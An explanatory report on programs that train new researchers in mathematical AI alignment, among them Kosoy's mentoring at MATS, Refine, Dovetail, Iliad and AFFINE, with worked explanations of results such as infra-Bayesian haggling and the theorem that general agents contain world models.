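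ALTER also found it hard to supervise this kind of work. Manheim screened research proposals but had limited ability to judge whether a project would do more for safety than for AI capabilities. He relied on informal advice from researchers elsewhere. ALTER described matching fellows with suitable mentors as a bottleneck. In 2023 it hoped to expand the fellowship and start internships or workshops on the LTA. By the end of 2024, ALTER had too little money to support promising safety researchers directly, and most of its own work was on policy.

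### Turning a sketch into mathematics

Kosoy was more successful with MATS, where she was one of 20 mentors for 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24. Two projects from that cohort show how she divides the agenda into pieces small enough for a short program. In each, the fellow took an idea Kosoy had sketched, made it precise and proved some basic results. Participants in the 2021 MATS pilot did a similar exercise, but they chose from posts by many researchers.

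One project dealt with the size of models, because many learning algorithms take longer as the number of possible environment states grows. An environment with 30 independent on-off switches has 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, although a description of the switches fits on one page. Kosoy had proposed "string machines", which build complicated automata from simpler parts, and outlined the definitions in a forum post. In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) made the definitions exact for machines that involve no chance, allowed machines to build other machines while running, and proved conditions under which the running time grows only polynomially. Finding efficient ways for an agent to learn with such machines is a separate problem on Kosoy's list.

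The other project, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, began with a draft in which Kosoy asked what happens when infra-Bayesian learners repeatedly play the same game with each other. The fellow's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Each player has a finite list of hypotheses about the other. A hypothesis is a small machine with a limited number of states. For each state, and for each move the player could make there, it specifies which replies are possible. The value of a hypothesis is the average score that the player can guarantee if the hypothesis is true:

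- "The other player always cooperates" has a value of 3, because the player can defect every time.
- "The other player copies my last move" has a value of 2, because steady cooperation is the best response.
- "The other player may do anything" has a value of 1, because the player can always defect. This hypothesis is always on the list, so the player never runs out.

The player discards every hypothesis that the moves so far contradict. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest value, breaking ties at random. It plays the best strategy for that hypothesis until the other player does something the hypothesis rules out, then picks again.

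### What the fellow proved about haggling

The post's first proposition is about a single player. If some hypothesis h on the player's list is true, the player's average score approaches at least the value of h as the player becomes more patient (gives more weight to distant rounds). This holds whatever the other player does, as long as it is consistent with h.

The proof relies on the player's optimism. Since h is true, nothing ever contradicts it, so it stays on the list. The player always picks a hypothesis with the highest value, so the one it is using guarantees a score at least as high as h does. That hypothesis may be false, but the player loses little by using it. Suppose play goes through a series of moves and returns to the same state of the hypothesis. The player's average score over this cycle must be about as high as the guaranteed score. Otherwise the other player could repeat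 the cycle forever without contradicting the hypothesis, and keep the player below that score.

The player can therefore fall well short of the promise only on moves outside such cycles, and the number of states limits how many such moves there are. The player loses a limited number of points to each false hypothesis before discarding it. With ten false hypotheses and a loss of at most 60 points to each, the total loss is at most 600 points, or 0.0006 points a round over a million rounds. A second proposition extends the result to every hypothesis of this type by giving more patient players longer lists of hypotheses.

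The proof also requires that the player can return to the starting state of any hypothesis, so that testing one hypothesis can't ruin the player's chances if another is true. This excludes an opponent who responds to a single defection by defecting forever. The hypotheses also don't include probabilities, so an opponent who defects at random in 1% of rounds fits only the hypothesis that anything may happen. The proposition therefore guarantees just 1 point a round against that opponent.

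These restrictions made the project manageable. When hypotheses contain no probabilities, the sets of distributions reduce to sets of possible replies, and the player knows for certain when a hypothesis has failed. A fellow could prove the result without most of the functional analysis on the reading list and still learn how infra-Bayesian guarantees work.

### What remains a conjecture

The more interesting claim is that when two players both learn this way, each begins by defecting to try to exploit the other. When this fails, both turn to less ambitious hypotheses. Eventually both would be satisfied with about 2 points a round, but they still have to begin cooperating at the same time.

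The post suggests that "password" hypotheses could solve this problem. A password hypothesis predicts that if a player makes a certain series of moves and then cooperates, the other player will cooperate forever, as long as the first player does too. If both players try many passwords of different lengths, they will probably each finish one at the same moment. Each then sees the other cooperate, as its hypothesis predicted, and neither has a reason to change.

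Such a result would be valuable because permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be equilibria of a repeated game, and standard game theory doesn't determine which will occur. A natural learning rule that usually led to cooperation would narrow the possibilities. However, if one player lowers its demands much faster than the other, both may end up defecting forever. With three or more players, some may form a coalition early and settle for an outcome worse than another they could have reached.

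The fellow presented this second part as conjectures with informal arguments and proved none of it. One conjecture requires password lengths to vary "enough", without defining how much. Kosoy, whose review appears with *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, thinks the idea is new and might be key to understanding how agents interact. She also writes that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present" about when the learners would converge, and warns that her review is "hardly impartial" because she guided the work.

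The project seems to have gone well as training, though it leaves the main research question open. The fellow produced clear definitions, a complete proof about one player and a list of problems that others could take up. The project also required a supervisor who already had the idea and could see which part of it a newcomer might finish.

### The mentorship program that never ran

In February 2025, Kosoy proposed her own program in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025). She planned to accept two to four people for a program running from the end of May to the end of August. They would receive a stipend, have a weekly video call with her and attend a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Each would choose a project from her list, which included string machines, and work alone or in a group. The best would become leading candidates for any research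 grants or jobs she managed to create.

Her requirements were closer to those for a research post than for a course. Applicants needed experience proving original theorems and had to solve several mathematics problems as a test. Kosoy soon wrote that interest was "modest" and asked people what had put them off. One reader wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, and Kosoy added some examples. Another had postponed deciding until after the online course in learning theory.

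A little over a year earlier, ALTER had collected well over 100 responses from people interested in mathematical alignment. The two figures aren't comparable, since filling in a form takes a few minutes and Kosoy wanted people who could already do research. But they suggest that the number of people interested in this work is a poor guide to how many could start it. Kosoy cancelled the program because she couldn't get funding, and advised people who wanted her as a mentor to apply to PIBBSS.

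Kosoy mentored Matthias Mayer at PIBBSS in 2025 and offered to take fellows again in 2026, with nearly the same requirements and type of project. PIBBSS pays the fellows and runs the program, so she can concentrate on the research. The possible fellowship at CORAL would also give a successful fellow somewhere to go next, which neither MATS nor ALTER could promise. But that fellowship depends on funding, and CORAL is very small.

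### CORAL's size and money

CORAL consisted of Kosoy and Appel when it asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. It wanted to employ a third researcher for about a year, but the appeal raised nothing. Kosoy had listed three likely causes of failure for the project: CORAL might not find a suitable person, the person might not be skilled enough, or the chosen line of research might not succeed.

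The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from five sources, including the British agency ARIA, MIRI and the donor lottery. Two of them, MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, had given their grants to Kosoy personally, so CORAL could not count on that money without her.

CORAL's fundraising on Manifund failed, but by mid-2026 it had funding until about the end of 2027, partly from ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute and partly from Open Philanthropy. CORAL was by then largely separate from ALTER, although Kosoy's salary still came through ALTER. Eighteen months of funding is enough to supervise several short projects, but hardly enough to train someone from the first textbook to independent research.

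### Many problems and one supervisor

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing program doesn't help much. Kosoy disagrees in the case of the LTA. Her 2023 overview lists at least 18 lines of research, many divided into smaller problems, and she believes people could work on many of these at the same time. She said then that she would put considerable effort into bringing in more researchers.

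The projects at MATS support part of her argument. A fellow who begins with a definition to complete or a lemma to prove can make progress sooner than one who must first find a question. Abram Demski's fellows, for example, may spend two of their ten weeks choosing a topic. Fellows who work on one agenda can also build on each other's results, as when one uses an earlier fellow's proof about string machines. Kosoy later offered five past projects by her MATS fellows as examples for new applicants, so the approach has worked more than once.

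It is less clear that the training produces successors. The first hire disappointed, Szucs left the field, and when CORAL looked for a third researcher, its only member besides Kosoy had been writing papers with her since at least 2016. There are far too few cases to show that the training is at fault, and a donor's bankruptcy, war in Israel and a series of short grants would have made it hard for anyone to build a team. Still, the public record shows fellows who completed a first project under Kosoy's guidance, but no new researcher who now leads part of the agenda without her.

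Until somebody does, Kosoy has to choose the problems, teach the background, judge the results and raise much of the money. She wouldn't have more time for this work if there were more open problems. If she fell ill or changed careers, most of the training would stop, though the lectures and reading list would remain.

Fellows also depend on the agenda being right. Kosoy calls it "our last best chance" to solve the technical problem of alignment, and values other agendas mainly where they can be combined with it. She argues that any basic question about intelligent agents matters for safety, because an AI system that lacks some aspect of intelligence will probably be too weak to protect people from dangerous AI, and one with an aspect that nobody understands will probably be misaligned. This argument would justify work on almost any problem about agency, so a newcomer can't use it to decide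 which to study first. Someone who doubts Kosoy's choice will find few others who know the mathematics well enough to give a second opinion.

Publishing in ordinary academic venues partly solves this. Appel presented a paper on regret bounds at COLT 2025, a leading conference on learning theory, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accepted one based on Kosoy's master's thesis. Fellows who learn to prove such results have a skill that universities recognize, and many experts outside alignment can check their proofs. But those experts have no particular reason to ask whether a theorem would make AI safer, so fellows still rely mainly on Kosoy to judge that.

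## Two small programs, Refine and Dovetail

Kosoy's fellows learn her way of seeing alignment along with her mathematics, and Adam Shimi thought apprenticeships in general had this weakness. In 2022, while leading a team at Conjecture that studied how sciences make progress, he ran Refine there to help newcomers invent their own agendas. Two years later Alex Altair took nearly the opposite approach with Dovetail, where he began paying fellows to work on problems from his agenda. Both programs were tiny, but their leaders published frank accounts that help show how much a mentor's agenda limits a newcomer and how long a new theorist needs to become productive.

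### How Refine worked

Shimi hoped to produce more researchers with their own distinctive agendas, like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Kosoy. Conjecture therefore looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. It argued that beginners overestimate how much they must know. It saw the field as having more breadth than depth, so that a few key ideas matter more than the whole literature, and it thought a lot of good conceptual work needs only basic mathematics and philosophy. Stating a new problem might not require hard mathematics, although proving theorems about Kosoy's infra-Bayesian learners does.

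The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the program, and the five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before the start, participants were to read five posts with different views of the problem, by Wentworth, Christiano, Andrew Critch, Evan Hubinger and Nate Soares. In the ten weeks set aside for developing ideas, each participant would explore an idea and then discuss it with Shimi, looking for its assumptions, its flaws and anything worth keeping. The participant would then pursue any promising questions the discussion raised or, if there were none, write the idea up and start on another. Shimi believes that science often advances through "productive mistakes", so he wanted a record even of abandoned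 ideas.

The design used very little of the experts' time. Five established researchers, including Kosoy, Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether it excited them. Shimi planned not to evaluate anyone during the program because he thought constant judgment was corrosive.

### A score of zero out of five

In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) gave the program 0 out of 5 against its original target of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still building an agenda, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last felt they needed to learn more before working directly on alignment.

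Refine went well by other measures. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although some participants had worked in the field before and he also received negative feedback. *Refine*, the forum entry edited by Ruby and Bagiński, includes a post in which one participant reports a useful discovery from the three months, though not a new agenda, under the title "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time".

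Shimi thought he had not tried hard enough to meet the target, starting with where he advertised. He had used websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist without actively looking for one. Even PIBBSS had struggled to attract social scientists.

He also blamed how he had selected participants. To work independently straight after the program, a person must want to start on conceptual alignment at once, cope with the emotional and financial strain, generate ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five did well on these criteria, but each needed to improve on at least one. Few people would have all four traits. If half of applicants had each trait, and the traits were unrelated, only one in 16 would have all four.

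Finally, Shimi thought he had taught the wrong things. Apart from giving feedback, he had mostly discussed two of his own ideas about why alignment is hard and how to reason about it. He would now begin with structured exercises, a quick tour of existing research and an attempt to find as many holes as possible in current models of the problem. He thought this would have helped participants understand alignment sooner, so he could have spent less time working out how their ideas related to it.

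These remedies partly conflict. A linguist who has never read about alignment would need more teaching than someone from the usual forums, leaving less time to develop an idea. Teaching existing research also brings back some of the risk Refine was meant to avoid, since newcomers may adopt the framings they study. A longer program could include both, but Refine had only three months.

Some researchers thought Shimi's measure was too harsh. One argued that even a program that did everything right should expect very few new directions, and that most successes would be variations on existing approaches. Another proposed asking experienced researchers whether the participants seemed well on the way to finding something new. A simple calculation supports these critics. If an excellent program turned one participant in ten into a researcher with a radically new agenda, a group of five would still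 produce no such researchers 59% of the time. Refine's result is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%, and it would have been unreasonable to expect a rate that high.

### Why Shimi stopped

Shimi did not run a second cohort, mainly because he had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new agendas. That goal left the hardest question, what must be done to solve alignment, to the trainees. He thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own. But he expected that time might be short, and his team at Conjecture was already working on that question.

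He also thought that others were better at running programs. When he conceived Refine, he had found no in-person program for people outside America and none that spent much time on conceptual alignment. By late 2022 he believed that MATS and PIBBSS were filling both gaps. He had shared some of his ideas about the history of science with the MATS organizers and hoped they would use them.

A reader pointed out that MATS, as an apprenticeship, was not a replacement for Refine. It did not emphasize new agendas and, at the time, recruited almost entirely from the same communities as Refine. Shimi agreed that MATS would probably not reach people with very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might. But most PIBBSS fellows also have a mentor, so that program doesn't test what happens when nobody supplies an agenda.

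### Dovetail's first fellows

Altair had no such doubt about what newcomers should work on. He had more problems than he could tackle and wanted other people to take some of them. In September 2024 he advertised a paid fellowship. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) describes how it went. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and a member of the team he had led at AI Safety Camp joined them automatically.

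He turned some people down because they did not really care about agent foundations or because their interests were too far from his. Others knew too little mathematics. A few were too advanced for him to help, a sign of how much the program depended on its one supervisor.

Dovetail's *Contributors* shows that the four had varied backgrounds. Two were undergraduates, at Harvard and the University of São Paulo, and one was doing a master's in applied mathematics. The fourth, Alfred Harwood, had a doctorate in physics and had become interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. By the next round he was leading the group with Altair.

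The money came from a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. By mid-February 2025 Altair had spent about $24,000 of it on the fellows, who earned $25 an hour and had worked nearly 1,000 hours between them. He spent another $3,840 on a website, illustrations, copy-editing and a set of recorded talks. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had planned, and he used the remaining money to keep them on for several more months.

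The first three months produced four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two posts of informal ideas, but no papers. Altair encourages explainers because people learn exactly what they don't understand by writing one, and because academics often have little incentive to explain their work clearly. He accepts that a good explainer takes a long time and may delay new results.

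Altair attributed the lack of papers mainly to a lack of results. In an experimental project, a newcomer can train a small model, test a hypothesis and report the answer within three months, even if the hypothesis is false. A theorist who fails to find a useful definition usually has much less to report. Altair also partly blamed himself. He knew of other people who had produced comparable results in three months, and said that he had not produced a result himself in three years of research.

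He was especially critical of how he had assigned projects. He let all four fellows choose what interested them most, and they chose four different topics. As a result, they collaborated less, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of every project, which made him less useful. He later thought some of them would have been just as happy working together. The group read papers together and talked on a private chat server with a few outside researchers, but their weekly meetings were too short for everyone to follow each other's work.

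### A larger second round

The next round had a second leader and more money. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Dovetail offered fellows £36,000 a year, prorated by hours worked, or about £6,900 for ten weeks of full-time work. Some fellows could then stay for a full year.

Selection took a long time for such a short fellowship. After a brief first interview, applicants spent an hour discussing possible projects with Dovetail. Dovetail then paid them £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a proposal, which they defended in another hour-long interview. This let both sides sample the work and back out if they disagreed about what was interesting. Fellows could expect two to five meetings a week, especially at the start, and had to write something up at the end.

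At least seven people took part, beginning in November 2025. Their subjects varied almost as much as those of the first four, judging by the schedule in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*. Léo Cymbalista introduced computational mechanics, which studies how much of a process's past an observer must remember to predict its future. Guillermo Martin spoke about the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximizing total reward. Two talks were about world models, and one of them presented the group's clearest result so far.

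### The theorem that general agents contain world models

That result extends a theorem from Google DeepMind. Some AI systems plan with an explicit model of their surroundings, while others just learn which actions work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent of either kind must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals. An outsider can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

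The theorem covers environments with a limited number of states, fixed rules and a way to get from any state to any other. A world model, in this setting, is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Suppose a robot presses a button to call an elevator, and the elevator comes 35% of the time. To find this number, a researcher can give the robot the following goal:

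*Either raise your left arm, and then get the elevator at most k times in 20 presses, or raise your right arm, and then get it more than k times.*

The robot has to commit with its first movement. If it always maximizes its chance of success, it raises the left arm only when "at most k" is the more likely outcome. The researcher repeats the question for different values of k and notes where the answer changes.

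| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best choice | A less reliable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Right arm | Usually right |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Right arm | Either |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Left arm | Either |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Left arm | Usually left |

The best choice changes after k = 6, so the researcher estimates the probability as 6/20, or 30%. With 2,000 presses, it would change after k = 699, giving an estimate of 34.95%. The same method works for every action and every pair of states, and together the estimates describe the whole environment.

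Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the elevator, with δ = 0.1 and n = 1,001, this is about 2 percentage points. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. But Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a useful model from the choices of agents that care only about the next step, even if those choices are perfect.

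This matters for safety because a recovered model could help people predict what an agent will do. The result also suggests that developers can't make an agent broadly capable while keeping it ignorant of its surroundings. But the agent "contains" a model only in the weak sense that the information is present in its behavior. There may be no separate part of the system that is the model.

### What the Dovetail fellow added

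The original proof assumes that the agent sees the true state of its environment, never acts at random, and is competent at a huge range of goals. In a 2025 advertisement, Dovetail suggested looking for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) did this and also removed the first two assumptions.

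Random choices are a problem because a robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise. Its chance of success would then be the average of the two options, which is at least half the chance of the better one. So a robot with no knowledge of elevators can have a failure rate of only one half on these goals. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2.

The less reliable robot in the table has δ = 0.2. It must raise the better arm more than half the time whenever that option has more than a 62.5% chance, as it does for k = 5 and k = 8. For values of k between these, it may favor either arm, so the estimate may be 25%, 30% or 35%. Cifuentes proved that the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the goals get longer, though it is larger than for an agent that never acts at random. An agent that performs well enough must therefore have learned about its environment, even if it sometimes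 acts at random.

The theorem also holds for agents with limited vision, even if every state looks the same to the robot. Once it has raised an arm, the robot can wander and press buttons at random, and it will eventually make its 20 presses without ever knowing it. Only the first decision matters, and to make it well, the robot has to know how often the elevator comes.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the setup. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without realizing it. If they referred only to what the agent can observe, a robot to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy. Cifuentes leaves to future work which parts of the environment can be recovered when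 goals are about observations. That version seems closer to real AI systems, which people train and test on things they can observe.

The change to the goals is the most direct answer to Dovetail's request. "At most 6 successes in 20 presses" sounds simple, but in the theorem's formal language it is a list of every order in which this could happen, and there are 60,460 of them. Cifuentes replaced it with a choice between just two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the elevator comes with probability p, the robot compares

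p with (1 − p)^s,

where s is the number of failures. With p = 0.3, three failures in a row are more likely than one success (34% against 30%), but four are less likely (24%). A perfect robot's two answers therefore show that p lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. More questions of this kind narrow the range quickly. For agents that never act at random, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n. At n = 10,000 this is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n, if constant factors are ignored.

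These are modest improvements to a theorem that people outside alignment also care about. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models as world models for AI agents, cites the extension. One citation is weak evidence of influence, but first projects in agent foundations rarely reach machine-learning researchers within a few months.

### Assumptions that newcomers inherit

Shimi's case for Refine was that specialist mentors pass on their assumptions, so newcomers with a generalist mentor should produce more varied work. Their work was less varied than he wanted. Perhaps mentors are only one source of conformity. Most of Refine's participants had come through the same websites, and they began by reading well-known alignment researchers. They also spent three months with Shimi, and much of his teaching covered his own ideas about the problem. Even without a research topic to promote,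 he may have influenced what they considered a good question.

Dovetail does not try to be neutral. Altair used "we" throughout its research wiki because he wanted the ideas to be part of the group's "background culture", although he expected members to keep their own beliefs and priorities. He had also rejected applicants whose interests were too far from his. If his fellows come to think as he does, it may be partly because he chose people who already did. The same may be true in any program where mentors select their own fellows, which makes the influence of mentoring hard to measure from the results.

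Cifuentes's paper shows how a newcomer can benefit from inherited assumptions. It takes its definitions of an agent, a goal and success from DeepMind, and its main proof follows the original closely. Working inside this framework, Cifuentes found that it gives an odd answer when the agent can't see, and identified the assumption responsible. Someone starting with new definitions might have avoided the oddity without noticing it, and would have had more trouble getting anyone to check the work.

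Shimi worried that the field's whole approach might be mistaken, in which case fellows who extend existing results would do a lot of careful work on the wrong problem. We can't tell from either program how likely that is. But Refine shows that removing the specialist mentor isn't enough to produce a different approach, and by doing so it lost a dependable source of problems that a beginner can finish.

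### How long a new theorist needs

After his AI Safety Camp project and the first Dovetail round, Altair concluded that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed. That would take up all of most fellowships, but his fellows were working part-time. The four of them shared about 960 paid hours, an average of about 240 each, which is six weeks at 40 hours a week. Later in 2025, Dovetail estimated in an advertisement that getting up to speed takes about six weeks. The two estimates may describe the same amount of work, although Dovetail also accepted people at half-time and did not say which schedule it meant.

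A full-time fellow who needs six weeks to prepare has only four left for research in a ten-week fellowship, so Dovetail pays about £1,730 per week of research. If the same person stays for a year, 46 weeks are left and the cost falls to about £780 per week of research. Long appointments are therefore better value for suitable fellows, but a supervisor may need the first ten weeks to find out who is suitable. For this reason, Altair and Harwood treat the short fellowship as an extended trial.

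They also warned applicants that results in their field seem to take longer than ten weeks. Cifuentes nearly managed it in that time, starting in November, giving a talk about the results on 31 January and dating the paper 4 February. The DeepMind theorem had supplied the definitions, a proof to adapt and a list of assumptions to remove, so much of the usual preparation was unnecessary. Treutlein and Hudson had a similarly well-defined question at MATS. In the same months at Dovetail, Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, wrote an introduction to an existing subject. That may have been the right project for someone at that stage, but it means that the length of a program is a poor guide to what any one fellow will produce.

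Refine set its participants a much harder task for the same period. They had to find a new question, show that it mattered and make some progress on it, without a proof to adapt. Even researchers who thought Shimi had judged the program too severely agreed that it was clearly too short. But one of them argued that a longer program needs a better leader, because talented people might do more if left alone. A fellow can recover fairly easily from losing three months to poor guidance, but losing two years is much worse.

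### Why Dovetail continued

Dovetail's first round would probably also have scored zero by Shimi's measure. Altair responded to the lack of results by giving the same people more time, since they had only just finished learning the background. He could do this because he wanted the work itself, and an explainer or a small lemma helps his agenda even if its author never becomes an independent researcher. By its own standard, Refine had little to show unless someone left with a new agenda.

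The leaders' other options mattered too. Shimi had a research team and believed its work was more neglected than training newcomers. Altair wanted to turn Dovetail into a proper organization, and the first round had moved him slightly towards leading other researchers and doing less research himself. He was unsure how good he was at either, and noted that getting funding and willing participants is imperfect evidence of ability, because he had seen people repeatedly get both without using them well.

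ARIA's grant then allowed Dovetail to take a larger group, and it recruited again in spring 2026. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) circulated a notice inviting applications from people with strong mathematical ability, with or without experience in AI safety. According to *Research Fellowship (2026)*, the new fellows were to start by 1 June. ARIA's *opportunity seed funding call* limits projects to two years, so Dovetail will probably need other funding before the end of 2027.

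## Courses and peer teaching at Iliad and AFFINE

Dovetail's first fellows spent most of three months learning the background, and Alex Altair had only four of them to supervise. Iliad and AFFINE try to teach the background to 16 or 30 people at once. Iliad uses a timetable, lectures and exercises with solutions, while AFFINE left much of the teaching to the participants.

### How a residency became a course

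Iliad's first training program was a six-week pilot research residency, run with PIBBSS in early 2026, in which mathematicians worked with established mentors. PIBBSS wanted the mathematicians to win philanthropic funding afterwards, either to start research groups or to support other projects. Effective Altruism's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a listing for applicants, accordingly describes a research proposal as the focus of the six weeks and lists a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority.

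Iliad then replaced the residency with two programs. The Intensive teaches the field in about a month. The Fellowship provides three months of mentored research, which Iliad considers enough time for substantial results. PrincInt helped run the first Fellowship from June to August. Iliad originally planned Intensives in London for April, June and August 2026, but later moved the August course to Berkeley, cut it to three weeks and scheduled it directly after Iliad's conference there. It also added courses in September, October and November.

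Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants to its April course. It looks mainly for mathematical ability, which usually comes from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and also considers research experience and motivation. One reader had taken university courses in calculus and probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis independently. Iliad said this background would probably have been enough in April, but that it couldn't predict later rounds. Participants receive $5,000 for travel and housing.

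### Nineteen subjects, one a day

Participants work from ten to six, five days a week. Iliad counts about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or about 130 hours over four weeks. These hours include lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and coding. On the day about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, participants choose between proving the main theorems and writing code. The coding exercises come from ARENA, a course in engineering for AI safety.

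The materials Iliad published after the April course have 19 modules, each meant for one day. Three introduce alignment and the methods that AI companies use. Five are about learning, from classical theory to the question of which training examples cause which behavior. Four cover what happens inside networks and whether different minds form the same concepts, and another four are about agency. The last three cover possible safety guarantees and their limits, including ways for an AI system to hide messages in ordinary text.

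The only module called agent foundations covers Löb's theorem, logical induction, updateless decision theory and several other subjects in a single day, though any of them could occupy a newcomer for weeks. A participant can learn which ideas exist and where to read about them, but will need much more study before working with someone like Abram Demski.

### A morning with an ideal agent

Part of another day covers AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives each a starting weight. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward according to the weighted average. No real computer could run AIXI, but participants prove things about it in a series of exercises.

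One of the main results is that AIXI's predictions become accurate. The proof is short if the true environment involves no chance. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be what the agent observes, and let M be the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions, given the agent's actions. The true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to everything that happens. If its starting weight is w, then M must give the whole sequence a probability of at least w, however long the sequence is:

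M(x₁) × M(x₂ | x₁) × … × M(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ≥ w.

Suppose w is 1/1,000. Then AIXI can give a probability of one half or less to what happens next at most nine times, because ten halves multiplied together make 1/1,024, which is less than w. The product of the probabilities AIXI gives to what happens can stay above w forever only if those probabilities approach 1, so AIXI eventually predicts what it will see with near certainty. The argument for environments that involve chance is longer and uses more probability theory.

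The result covers only the consequences of actions AIXI takes. Suppose AIXI gets half a point a round and has a button it has never pressed. It assigns a 40% probability to the button raising its reward to one point a round forever, and 60% to the button ending its reward forever. Pressing would therefore yield an expected 0.4 points a round, less than it gets now, so AIXI never presses. Its predictions all come true, but if the button would have raised its reward, it gets half of what it could.

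The module also shows that AIXI eventually performs well in environments where learning to do so is possible. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because nobody can find out what the button does without risking everything. The button is an example of what Vanessa Kosoy calls a trap. The proof about predictions requires w to be above zero, so it leaves the grain of truth problem unsolved. These are simple forms of two of the main difficulties behind Kosoy's agenda, and participants need little more than conditional probability and limits to follow them.

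### Teaching a subject that experts still dispute

Iliad's materials also include an argument about consistent preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can offer a series of exchanges that each look acceptable but together leave that person worse off. Iliad concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximizing a utility function, a single scale that ranks all outcomes.

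A reader who had published a criticism of this conclusion was surprised to find it there, and noted that Kosoy also considers that version of the argument weak. One difficulty is that an agent may have no preference between some options, yet still avoid losses by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Another reader accepted the criticism but thought people can usually rank the outcomes of real tasks, for example by profit.

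Iliad has to choose among positions that specialists still argue about. In an older subject, such disputes would normally be settled before the material reached a beginners' course. A participant who has one day for the topic can't easily tell which claims are safe to rely on, so the course depends on teachers who know the objections as well as the theorems.

Participants in the first cohort, in April, generally liked the course and would recommend it. But Iliad admits that the teaching was not consistently as good as it wanted, and some participants questioned the choice of topics. Iliad seems to have published feedback only from that cohort.

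### From the Intensive to the Fellowship

About 20 people contributed to materials for a course with 16 participants, so the Intensive saves experts' time only when it is repeated. Six courses a year would train 96 people at 16 per course, or 180 at 30 per course, the largest cohort size Iliad has considered. Others can also use the materials for free. The Fields Institute lists them as suggested reading for Yevgeny Liokumovich's graduate course, which has room for 60 students, and they are on the reading list for the newest Dovetail fellowship. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to enter the field, recommends the Intensive as the full-time course on theory.

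Participants who do very well in the Intensive can use it as a route into the Fellowship. This matters most for people without substantial mathematical research, who would otherwise find the Fellowship hard to enter. Iliad looks for the sort of person who would be doing a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but doesn't require the degree.

The 2026 dates limited this route. The August Intensive ended three days before applications closed for the October Fellowship, so its participants could apply after finishing the course. Participants who began in September started after that deadline and were only halfway through the course at the next one, so the December Fellowship was the first they could apply for after finishing.

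Iliad has tried to find some of its fellows' mentors among its own teachers. It advertised for curriculum developers who would write course materials, do original research and mentor fellows. This gives Iliad more mentors, though each has less time for any one fellow. The autumn Fellowship ended only on 4 December and the later cohorts are still running, so it is too early to judge what the fellows have produced.

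### Peer teaching at AFFINE

AFFINE's organizers think there are too few good mentors, and they argue that working under a mentor discourages the independence people need for new ideas. At AFFINE's first seminar, the 30 participants learned mostly from each other, in conversation and in sessions booked through an app. The organizers held talks and workshops four days a week and left two days for sessions that participants arranged themselves.

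Peer teaching could save experts' time. Suppose a mentor spends an hour explaining a theorem to one of 30 participants, and in each later round every participant who knows it explains it to someone new. The number who know it doubles each round, so all 30 could know it after five more rounds, and the mentor has spent one hour instead of 30. A lecture would also take the mentor only an hour, but 30 listeners can't each stop the speaker whenever they get lost. Like Altair, AFFINE also values what people learn by explaining a subject.

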